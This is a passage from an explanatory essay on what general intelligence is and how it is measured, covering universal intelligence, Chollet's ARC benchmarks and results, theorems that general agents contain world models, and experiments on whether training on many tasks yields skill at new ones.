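The score is also impossible to calculate. No general method can find the shortest program for every environment, so someone who has a 500-bit program usually can't rule out a shorter one. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. A sequence of digits is random if it contains no pattern. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many and accept the remaining doubt. If randomness meant passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.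 To estimate Υ, a tester can generate random programs, use each one as an environment and give more weight to the shorter ones. The estimate will be rough, but that doesn't make the definition wrong. Legg and Veness built a prototype of this kind in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and used it to compare several artificial agents.

A third objection is that Υ counts only performance, ignoring the agent's inner workings and the amount of computing it uses. Legg and Hutter respond that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument for ignoring brain size, but it is less clear that inner workings never matter.

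### The look-up table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the hardest case for any definition of intelligence by performance. He was criticizing the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that fits into the time allowed. The machine finds the conversation so far in this list and prints the next line. It would pass the test just by looking up replies, and Block concluded that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'.

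A lookup table could also get a high Υ, because a large enough finite table of AIXI's moves could come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so a finite number of environments have nearly all the weight, and the total reward in each is bounded.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. Each round of the coin game can end in three ways, so a table covering 100 rounds would need an entry for each of about 5 × 10^47 possible histories. After 170 rounds, it would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The counting policy needs only two numbers, the flips so far and the heads among them. The possibilities multiply even faster in conversation. If a judge has just ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10^80 possible 80-word inputs. Any real machine that handles all of them must be using some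 regularity in language, because it has no room to store the answers.

Even with this reply, Block has shown that good performance and intelligence are different concepts, because such a machine is logically possible. But because the table would have to be so large, performance can still be good evidence of intelligence if the tests cover far more situations than the system could have stored. A test with a hundred known pairs of coins fails this condition, and so does an exam whose questions have leaked. *Universal Intelligence* mentions a proposal to make the condition explicit by requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out tables.

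The Turing test is also a poor definition of intelligence because a machine has to seem human to pass it, even if that means hiding how fast it can do arithmetic and faking typing mistakes. If passing were part of the definition of general intelligence, a human-like persona would be compulsory and premise 4 would fail, but Υ doesn't require a machine to seem human.

### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. He thinks this efficiency should be measured instead of performance. Priors are whatever the system knows at the start, whether from evolution or a programmer, and experience is the data and practice it gets afterwards.

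He argues that anyone with unlimited priors or unlimited data can give a system skill. Suppose the task is to guess how many heads two coins will show, when each lands heads nine times in ten. An intelligent programmer who knows these odds can write an unintelligent program that always guesses two, which supplies the skill as a prior. A company can train a network on a billion tosses, which supplies it as experience. A child may work it out after a dozen tosses. The program, the network and the child all end up making the same guesses, so a test of final skill can't distinguish them, but only the child has learned much from little experience.

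Chollet's formula for intelligence is a ratio averaged over a chosen range of tasks. For each task, it roughly divides the difficulty of the generalization (how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen) by the sum of the system's relevant priors and experience. A system that already contains the solution gets no credit, however well it performs, because it has nothing to generalize.

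The two definitions overlap more than they seem to. An agent that learns slowly also loses reward under Υ, and Legg and Hutter point out that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data. But Υ gives full credit for knowledge an agent starts with, which Chollet's measure discounts.

How the system acquired its skill matters a lot for premise 3, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants a diagnosis. The premise is supposed to identify systems that will handle the next task as well as the last one, as the counting policy would and the colour table would not.

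Chollet's definition also has problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of his paper, expresses doubt that generalization can be measured, and there is also no good way to measure the priors inside a large trained network. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially pass. It also argues that Chollet's definition may be too narrow when one kind of puzzle is used to represent new tasks, because it may then measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

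### The ARC tests

Chollet's puzzles are the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which he introduced in the same paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. For example, the inputs might contain green outlines, and the outputs the same outlines filled with yellow. Every test task has its own rule, so a solver can't practise it beforehand. The tasks avoid language and school knowledge, and assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that the world contains objects, and elementary counting and geometry. All test-takers therefore start with roughly the same relevant knowledge.

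A second, harder version, ARC-AGI-2, was still difficult for machines in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's public competition, found that people with no training could solve every task, while the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks the next year, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

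*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry in which several copies of a language model each wrote programs to transform the grids and tested them on the examples. Another stage then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many complementary design and training choices.

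ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels of increasing difficulty. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan.

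The score also depends on efficiency. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

When the games came out, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. By July the best verified AI score was 7.78%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 99.9% in September. The table also includes the December scores that Faisal reports.

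| Model | Standard setup | Setup with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score in the second setup. It solved all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The weights were the same in both setups, so the low score was partly due to limited memory.

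Which column to use depends on the comparison. The standard setup treats all models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to succeed in it. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the second column seems fairer for comparing models with human players.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can succeed at tasks it wasn't prepared for. The September score came from games that the organisers had not published, so Astra can't have been reproducing stored solutions. It also finished levels efficiently, without endless trial and error. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. One run of Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines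 even after machines could finish the games.

The score leaves out everything a model learned before the game began, although Chollet's definition counts all relevant experience. A large language model has already read more than any person could in many lifetimes. ARC controls for this with tasks for which most of that reading should be useless, but general practice at puzzles and programming may still help a great deal.

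Systems without that background do much worse. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the original ARC tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that nobody has come close to solving ARC as a test of learning from little data. By December another small network trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, where Frieder's entry scored 87.22%. Frieder's model was more than two thousand times larger, so earlier training can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a good part of it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, also found that systems of similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

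Passing ARC also leaves much of the range of goals and environments untested. The games are small, they respond to the same action in the same way every time, and each has a definite end. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra has it. *Continual-ARC* (2026) adds that ARC measures learning within a single episode, so it doesn't test whether a system keeps a skill for the next task or gets better at similar tasks.

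Success on new puzzles doesn't guarantee success at ordinary work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Tasks that nobody prepared for

Premise 3 is too weak. With enough preparation, a system could succeed at every task on any fixed list, however long, and still fail at a task outside it. The premise should be that success across a wide enough range of goals and environments, *including ones that nobody prepared the system for*, is general intelligence.

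Both camps could accept this version. Legg and Hutter's range already includes every computable environment, far more than any builder could prepare for, and Chollet's definition centers on new tasks. They would still disagree about whether needing a thousand times more data than a person makes a system less intelligent. The argument about expert systems doesn't depend on the answer, since it concerns what a system can eventually do.

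Preparation and transfer are both matters of degree, so anyone who claims that a system is general has to specify how different the new tasks were from the old ones.

The extra condition also makes premise 2 harder to use. Once builders add a task, the system is no longer unprepared for it. If someone gives MYCIN rules about fluids for cholera patients, MYCIN gives better medical advice, but its success with cholera is no longer evidence that it can handle a disease its builders left out. For the argument to work, what builders add must also transfer to tasks they didn't prepare the system for.

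## Why success at many goals requires a model of the world

A system can succeed at tasks nobody prepared it for only if it already has something useful for them. One candidate is a world model, which is information that could be used to predict the results of actions in an environment. A robot with a world model of a warehouse and enough computing power can work out how to reach any goal there, including new ones. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a general system needs a world model.

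The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case that success at many goals doesn't require a model of the world. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) described mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Their designers split the control system into parallel parts that each connected perception directly to action, rather than through a central model. Brooks concluded that, for simple kinds of intelligence, explicit models get in the way and it is better to use the world as its own model. For example, a robot that can see a wall doesn't need a map to avoid it. The historical study *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a later passage in which Brooks remarked that critics often took him to be advocating no representation at all.

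A theorem limits how far this approach can go. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a world model, whether or not anyone designed it to have one.

### The setting

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action in each one. P is the fixed probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model here is a list of estimates of all these probabilities. This is narrower than common usage, since people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*).

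Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees the current state, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. They assume nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Two sequences satisfy this goal, and each has three steps, so the goal has a depth of three.

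The theorem allows the agent to fall short of the best possible agent by up to a set fraction, called its failure rate, δ. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.5 must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to some depth n.

Given such an agent, someone who sees only which actions it chooses for which goals can estimate every P in the environment, with an error of at most

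√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose an action works with probability P = 0.5. If an agent is perfect at goals up to depth 101, an estimate of P inferred from its behavior is off by at most 0.071. If the agent achieves those goals only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.1. For the same agent at goals up to depth 10,001, the limit falls to 0.01. So an agent that handles very long goals must have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

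Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 101 has an error limit of 0.014, which is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

### How the agent's choices reveal a probability

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Imagine a robot in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. The questioner doesn't know this figure and never sees the door. He gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

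- pull the left lever, then push the door ten times, with the door opening at most k times
- pull the right lever, then push the door ten times, with the door opening more than k times

The robot has to pull a lever before its first push, which commits it to a prediction. It can always get back to the door and has unlimited time, so which lever is better depends only on how often the door opens. The questioner repeats the offer with different values of k.

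| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left when k reaches 7. The questioner divides the midpoint between 6 and 7 by the number of pushes, ten, and gets an estimate of 0.65.

A robot with a δ of 0.5 may pick the worse lever as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. The robot can therefore make a mistake at 6 or 7, where the two levers' chances are fairly close, but not at 5 or 8. So it must switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.55 and 0.75. More pushes narrow this range. In 1,000 pushes the door will open about 700 times, give or take a few dozen, so a robot that bets on 600 or fewer is almost certain to fail.

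The questioner recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every action, state and outcome. Brooks's advice doesn't help because the robot can't check the door before choosing a lever.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", an earlier attempt to reach the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with a controller that does the same thing in every state, although people often take it to mean that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. By that standard, "always guess one" would count as a model of two coins. The bets rule this out, because a robot that always pulls the left lever fails badly when k is small.

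### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. They trained ten agents for each length and used a simplified version of the questioning. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

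| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals halved the error for the most experienced agents but made little difference for the least experienced ones. This is to be expected, since questioning an agent can't extract information it doesn't have.

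Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method worked anyway because the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance on the bets.

The experiment is weaker evidence on the dispute with Brooks because its agents already contained an explicit model and planned with it. It shows that the questioning method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent built without an explicit model would have acquired one. The argument for that claim relies on the proof.

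### Agents that look one step ahead

The paper's second theorem concerns agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, meaning their goals all have the form "be in one of these states after the next action". Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover any transition probability from such an agent, even if it is perfect.

Suppose the robot can push the door or pull it, and it always pushes. The questioner can infer that pushing works at least as well as pulling, but not how often either works. Pushing might succeed 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing 9% and pulling 8%, or both might succeed equally often. The robot can choose by ranking the two actions, without knowing their success rates.

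A rulebook with one entry for each situation works the same way. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), a policy that is optimal for a single goal carries n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, exactly enough to name one action for each state. The environment in the experiment had up to 500 non-zero probabilities, which 46 bits can't specify even roughly.

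This helps explain how MYCIN could prescribe as well as specialists without any information about what happens to a patient over time. It had to choose a treatment from the facts it was given, and a good rule for each set of facts was enough.

Brooks's robots are also consistent with the theorems, because steering around furniture mostly requires reacting correctly to what the robot sees now. The first theorem doesn't contradict his engineering advice either, since it doesn't require a separate component that serves as a map. The stronger view, that all intelligent behaviour could arise without a model of any kind, is false for agents that meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues conclude that avoiding the work of learning a model no longer justifies leaving out explicit models, and they see their result as support for designs that include one, such as LeCun's.

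### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption, but only for failure rates below one half. The restriction is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to pick a lever succeeds exactly half the time, whatever k is and however often the door opens. It therefore does at least half as well as the best possible robot without any information about the door. So the limits given earlier for a δ of 0.5 hold only for agents that don't choose at random.

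Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that can't see the true state of the environment. Even a blind robot will reach the door again and again if it wanders at random for long enough, so it can carry out either bet. It only has to know which is more likely to succeed. But this extension is less impressive than it first sounds, because the goals are still about whether the door really opened, which the robot may never find out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the robot observes, a completely blind robot could be perfect without knowing anything about its environment. The proof also works only if there is no penalty for taking a long time.

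Cifuentes's third improvement greatly reduces what the agent must be good at. A bet on at most six openings in ten pushes covers 848 possible sequences of openings and failures, but he uses goals with only two sequences. For example, one lever might bet that the next three pushes all open the door, and the other that the next push fails. For the 70% door, the first bet has a 34% chance of winning and the second has 30%, so a perfect robot bets on three openings. If the first bet requires four openings in a row, its chance falls to 24%, and the robot bets on the failure. Those two choices alone put P between about 0.68 and 0.72.

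With these goals, the limit on the error also shrinks faster as the depth n increases. It is roughly proportional to log n / n, while the original limit is proportional to 1/√n. Going from depth 100 to depth 10,000 reduces the original limit by a factor of 10 and the new one by a factor of about 50.

The original proof needed only a small selection of the goals of depth 10,000, and Cifuentes showed that these can be quite simple. The reduction matters because critics could fairly object that no real agent is competent at every goal of that depth.

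### When the environment changes

The theorems so far concern new goals in a familiar environment, but general intelligence also requires coping with new environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already studied agents that can adapt to a large range of changes in an environment without retraining, as long as someone tells them what has changed. They proved that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what causes what as well as what tends to occur together. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model has to be.

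Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. She can't experiment on them to learn its effects, so she has to infer them from what she knows about the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms. If the treatment is a drug that lowers fever, a doctor who knows that infection causes fever will still check a patient with a normal temperature for infection. If she knew only that fever and infection usually occur together, she might send him home.

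The kind of model recovered from the bets might not be enough for this doctor. It gives the probability of each next state, but when two things change at the same moment, it usually doesn't show which caused the other. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment.

The causal theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its proof covers only decisions that don't themselves alter the environment, such as diagnoses and predictions. Richens and Everitt expect that the second condition isn't essential, and that agents able to handle fewer changes would have a less complete causal model.

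In practice, an agent may have to work out for itself which environment it is in. For example, a robot might make deliveries to the emergency departments of two hospitals with identical lobbies, where the department is to the left in one and to the right in the other. Nothing in the lobby shows which way to go, so if the robot does well in both hospitals, its memory must contain something from earlier in the trip that distinguishes them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any kind of memory, provided that the two environments require different actions at the same point and that the wrong action hurts performance enough.

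### Where the information comes from

All these results concern the information in an agent's choices, not how it got there. A gigantic look-up table that lists the right lever for every bet would reveal the door's probability just as the robot does. To fill in the table, its builders would have had to know the probability or get the right answers from someone who did. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out expert systems broadening by accumulation.

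Accumulation would be very wasteful. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the model of the 20-state environment needs at most about 500 numbers, however deep the goals are. Anyone with those numbers and a planning procedure can work out answers as needed, including to questions nobody anticipated.

Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some systems have abilities that nobody trained them for. Training on enough simple tasks would force a system to acquire a world model, and the model would then contain enough information for every other task in that environment. This is the best theoretical reason so far to expect broadening by transfer. But the theorem proves only that the policy contains the model. The system might still be unable to use the model for planning, and so might fail at tasks it wasn't trained on.

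The theorem also assumes a competent agent and doesn't explain how to build one. It shows that a general agent must have a world model, but not which training method, if any, will produce one. If anything, it makes the task look harder, since Richens and colleagues conclude that building an agent able to handle a wide range of long tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world.

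We also can't simply apply the theorem to the whole world as a single large environment, because the real world changes and no agent sees all of it. Nayebi's version handles hidden states better than Cifuentes's does, because its bets are about what the agent will observe. But as Nayebi writes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals". A system that has succeeded at thousands of programming tasks must have information about software, but its success doesn't show whether it also has information about cholera.

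### World models and personality

For premise 4, these theorems add a world model to what a system needs to succeed, but they imply nothing about personality. The model gives the probability that the door will open. It doesn't include a preference for open doors or a tendency to get frustrated when a door sticks, so two robots with opposite goals could share the same model.

One of Nayebi's results concerns an agent whose tasks come from several regimes, where the same question calls for opposite bets depending on the regime. For example, an animal that hears a rustle in the grass should run if there are predators about and ignore it if there are none. If the agent does well in every regime, its memory must keep track of the current one. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to moods and bodily drives, which also influence behaviour across many tasks. He claims only that a capable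 agent is organised this way, not that it feels anything.

In a coin game where someone occasionally swaps fair coins for biased ones, a single stored number could be enough to track which kind is in use. That number serves some of the same functions as a mood in an animal, but the proof doesn't require it to resemble a human mood in any other way.

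## Whether training on many tasks produces skill at new ones

The theorems about world models don't show how to build a general agent. The usual approach is to train a single network on as many tasks as possible and hope that at some point it becomes good at others too. Some neural networks do reach such a point, although Cyc never reached the turning point that Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted for it.

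### A threshold in a small experiment

The clearest demonstration is *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Raventós and colleagues used small transformers to test how many tasks a transformer must train on before it can do this with a task it has never seen.

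Each task was a hidden rule for turning eight numbers into one. The rule multiplied each number by a fixed amount and added up the results, and the researchers added random noise to the total. The network saw 16 examples of the same rule in sequence and predicted each output from the examples before it. For training, the researchers drew M rules at random and used only those, with fresh inputs every time. They then tested the network on other rules.

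In this setting, one can calculate exactly what a perfect memoriser and a perfect generaliser would predict. Suppose a rule has only one input, such as a taxi fare that depends on distance, and training covered two cities, one charging $1 a kilometre and the other $3. The memorising predictor is built on the assumption that the current city is one of those two, so it averages their rates, giving more weight to the one that better fits the fares seen so far. The generalising predictor, ridge regression, fits a rate to those fares without using the known rates, and pulls its estimate slightly towards zero to reduce the effect of noise. The table uses the same noise level as the experiment.

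| Fares so far | True rate | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1 km ride for $2.60 in the $3 city | $3.00 | $2.98 | $2.08 |
| Sixteen 1 km rides for $1.80 each in a new city | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.77 |

The memoriser does better in a city from its training, especially after only a ride or two, but never gets the new city right. Because training used only the M known rules, the memoriser also has the lowest possible training error, however large M is.

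Networks trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the memoriser. With more rules they moved towards ridge regression, and the decisive change came between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (roughly 16,000 and 33,000). Extra practice on the same rules made networks more like the memoriser below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Networks above the threshold also did much better on new rules than a perfect memoriser with the same list would have, so they weren't just using the nearest rule from training.

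So training on more tasks can produce skill at new ones without anyone programming the general method. The exact threshold has no special significance, since a smaller network switched to the general method at about 2,900 rules, and rules with more inputs raised the threshold. But it is odd that a network would generalise at all, because generalising required it to perform worse on its training tasks than it could have.

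### Why a network would stop memorising

One explanation is that the network runs out of capacity to memorise. This fits the experiment's finding that larger networks needed more rules before they generalised. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found a different explanation in a simpler task. They gave every item in a list a random label, +1 or −1. The network's input contained 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them, and the network had to supply the missing label. It could either memorise the label of every item on the list or learn to find the matching item in the input and copy its label. Only copying works for items that aren't on the list.

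The network memorised with far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied with far more. Close to that threshold, some networks ended up memorising and others copying, though they differed only in their random starting weights, and few did a mixture of both.

Nguyen and Reddy concluded that largely separate parts of the network did the memorising and the copying, and that the outcome depended on which part learned faster. Once either part gets most of the answers right, little error remains for the other to learn from. A longer list takes longer to memorise but doesn't make copying any harder to learn, so with enough items the network learns to copy first. The network's capacity didn't decide the outcome here, although they note that capacity could be the limit in other designs.

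Even if a network relies mainly on copying at first, its memorising part keeps improving slowly. If training continues for long enough with a penalty on large weights in the copying part, the network loses the ability to copy. This loss doesn't show in its training score, because by then the network has memorised the answers.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in three kinds of task, one of which is almost the coin game. The network is given the colours of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. It can either compare the draws with the urns used in training, like the colour table, or count the colours so far, like the counting policy. Wurgaft and colleagues explain which method the network uses as a trade-off between accuracy on the training data and complexity. Counting is favoured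 early in training because it is simple. A long list of urns is more complex but more accurate on those urns, and with enough training the gain in accuracy outweighs the complexity. A formula based on this idea, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

Both explanations imply that variety helps because it makes memorisation slower or less efficient than learning a general method. The number of tasks therefore matters only in relation to the amount of training. A company that trains a system for twice as long on the same tasks could make it worse at new ones.

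### How different the tasks are

The 2023 experiment drew its new rules from the same random source as its training rules, so they were not unusual. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left part of the range of rules out of training. Each rule had ten inputs and corresponded to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and together these directions form a sphere. The training rules came only from a cap around one pole, while the test rules came from the whole sphere, including the opposite pole.

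When the cap extended less than about 120° from its centre, the network did well on rules inside the cap and worse on rules outside it. With a larger cap, it did equally well on all rules, even those nearly opposite the centre. Noisy outputs raised this threshold to about 135°.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, leaving only a small region the network hadn't trained on. But networks trained on caps as small as 45°, which cover less than 1% of the sphere, also showed some ability outside them.

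Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of rules, training 480 networks. Networks trained on few rules memorised them. Those trained on many similar rules could handle new rules of the same sort but no others. Only networks trained on many rules spread over a wide range could handle new rules of every sort. A system can therefore generalise well within its speciality without generalising beyond it.

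Training on more tasks can even make a model worse at new ones. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer whose training and test tasks come from different sources. Adding training tasks reduces the error when the test tasks resemble common training tasks, but can increase it when they resemble only rare ones.

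These studies can measure how far a new task is from the old ones because their tasks are directions in space. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between filing a tax return and treating cholera, so the same kind of experiment is much harder to interpret with realistic tasks.

### Agents trained in many environments

DeepMind tested this in several large experiments in the early 2020s. In 2021 it trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generated millions of tasks. The agents could then play some games they had never practised, including versions of hide-and-seek. Gato, from 2022, was a single network that played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It learned about 600 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of experts, so it came close to purely accumulating skills. DeepMind then trained it further on four tasks from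 outside the set. The earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing. AdA, from 2023, could remember its previous attempts at a task. It worked out new XLand tasks within a few tries, about as quickly as people did, and it got better at this when DeepMind enlarged the pool of training tasks.

Most such agents are now language models, which have already learned a great deal from text. A typical training environment imitates a piece of software. It contains a database, tools for reading and changing it, and tasks that a program or another model can grade. In a flight-booking environment, for example, the agent has to check for seats, make the booking and then update the calendar.

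Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, automatically generated 1,978 of these environments, with nearly 20,000 tools between them. The average score across four test areas rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments, with smaller gains after that.

This is good evidence that variety helps with tasks outside the training set, but the gains varied widely. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average gain. In a separate set of tests, the larger of the two trained models completed 4.4% of tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, the same as before training. On the note-taking service Notion, it went from 0% to 3.6%. The tasks were feasible, since OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed more than 40% on each service.

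The number of environments may also overstate how varied they are. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, distinguish between giving an agent more attempts at a task, more tasks under the same rules, and environments with different rules. They count two environments as different only if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them. Two databases with different contents but the same kinds of tools would differ very little by this standard. They argue that agents need environments with new rules in particular, because practice under fixed rules mainly improves performance under those rules.

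*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of training environments can mean little by itself. It compares language models trained in 85 environments with models from two rival projects that used more. The table gives the average score over several tests of tool use.

| Training | Environments | 4-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
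| AWM | 526 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The project with the most environments did worst, and its larger model scored slightly lower than the untrained one. This suggests that quality can matter more than quantity, but it doesn't show that fewer environments are better, because the projects also differed in how they wrote and checked their tasks. Even the EnvFactory models got worse in one area, telecom customer service, where scores fell at all three sizes that Xu and colleagues tested, from 21.9% to 13.2% in the largest.

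Xu and colleagues also report diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect the second to help less even if returns weren't diminishing.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, separated the effect of variety from that of quantity by keeping the number of training problems fixed at 20,000. One group of models trained only on writing programs to match given inputs and outputs. Another group's problems were divided equally between that task and three others: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test. The second group did better in mathematics, which was not part of this training for either group.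 In programming, its first attempts were right slightly less often, but it was more likely to solve a problem within ten attempts. Four closely related tasks are a small sample, but the second group's gains can't be explained by more practice.

### Where transfer was weak

The results are less encouraging when the environments have little in common. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five: an online shop, a question-answering task with a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a simple grid world. These are the scores for the larger model, which had 7 billion weights.

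| Trained in | Shop | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Shop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| Search | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| Crafting | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| Household | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| Grid world | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. A smaller model gained 51 points where it trained and 3.3 in the other environments.

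The exceptions help explain what transfers. Training on search, for example, raised the shop score by 18 points. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's entire request into the shop's search box, while the search-trained model had learned to pick out the key details, a skill useful in both tasks.

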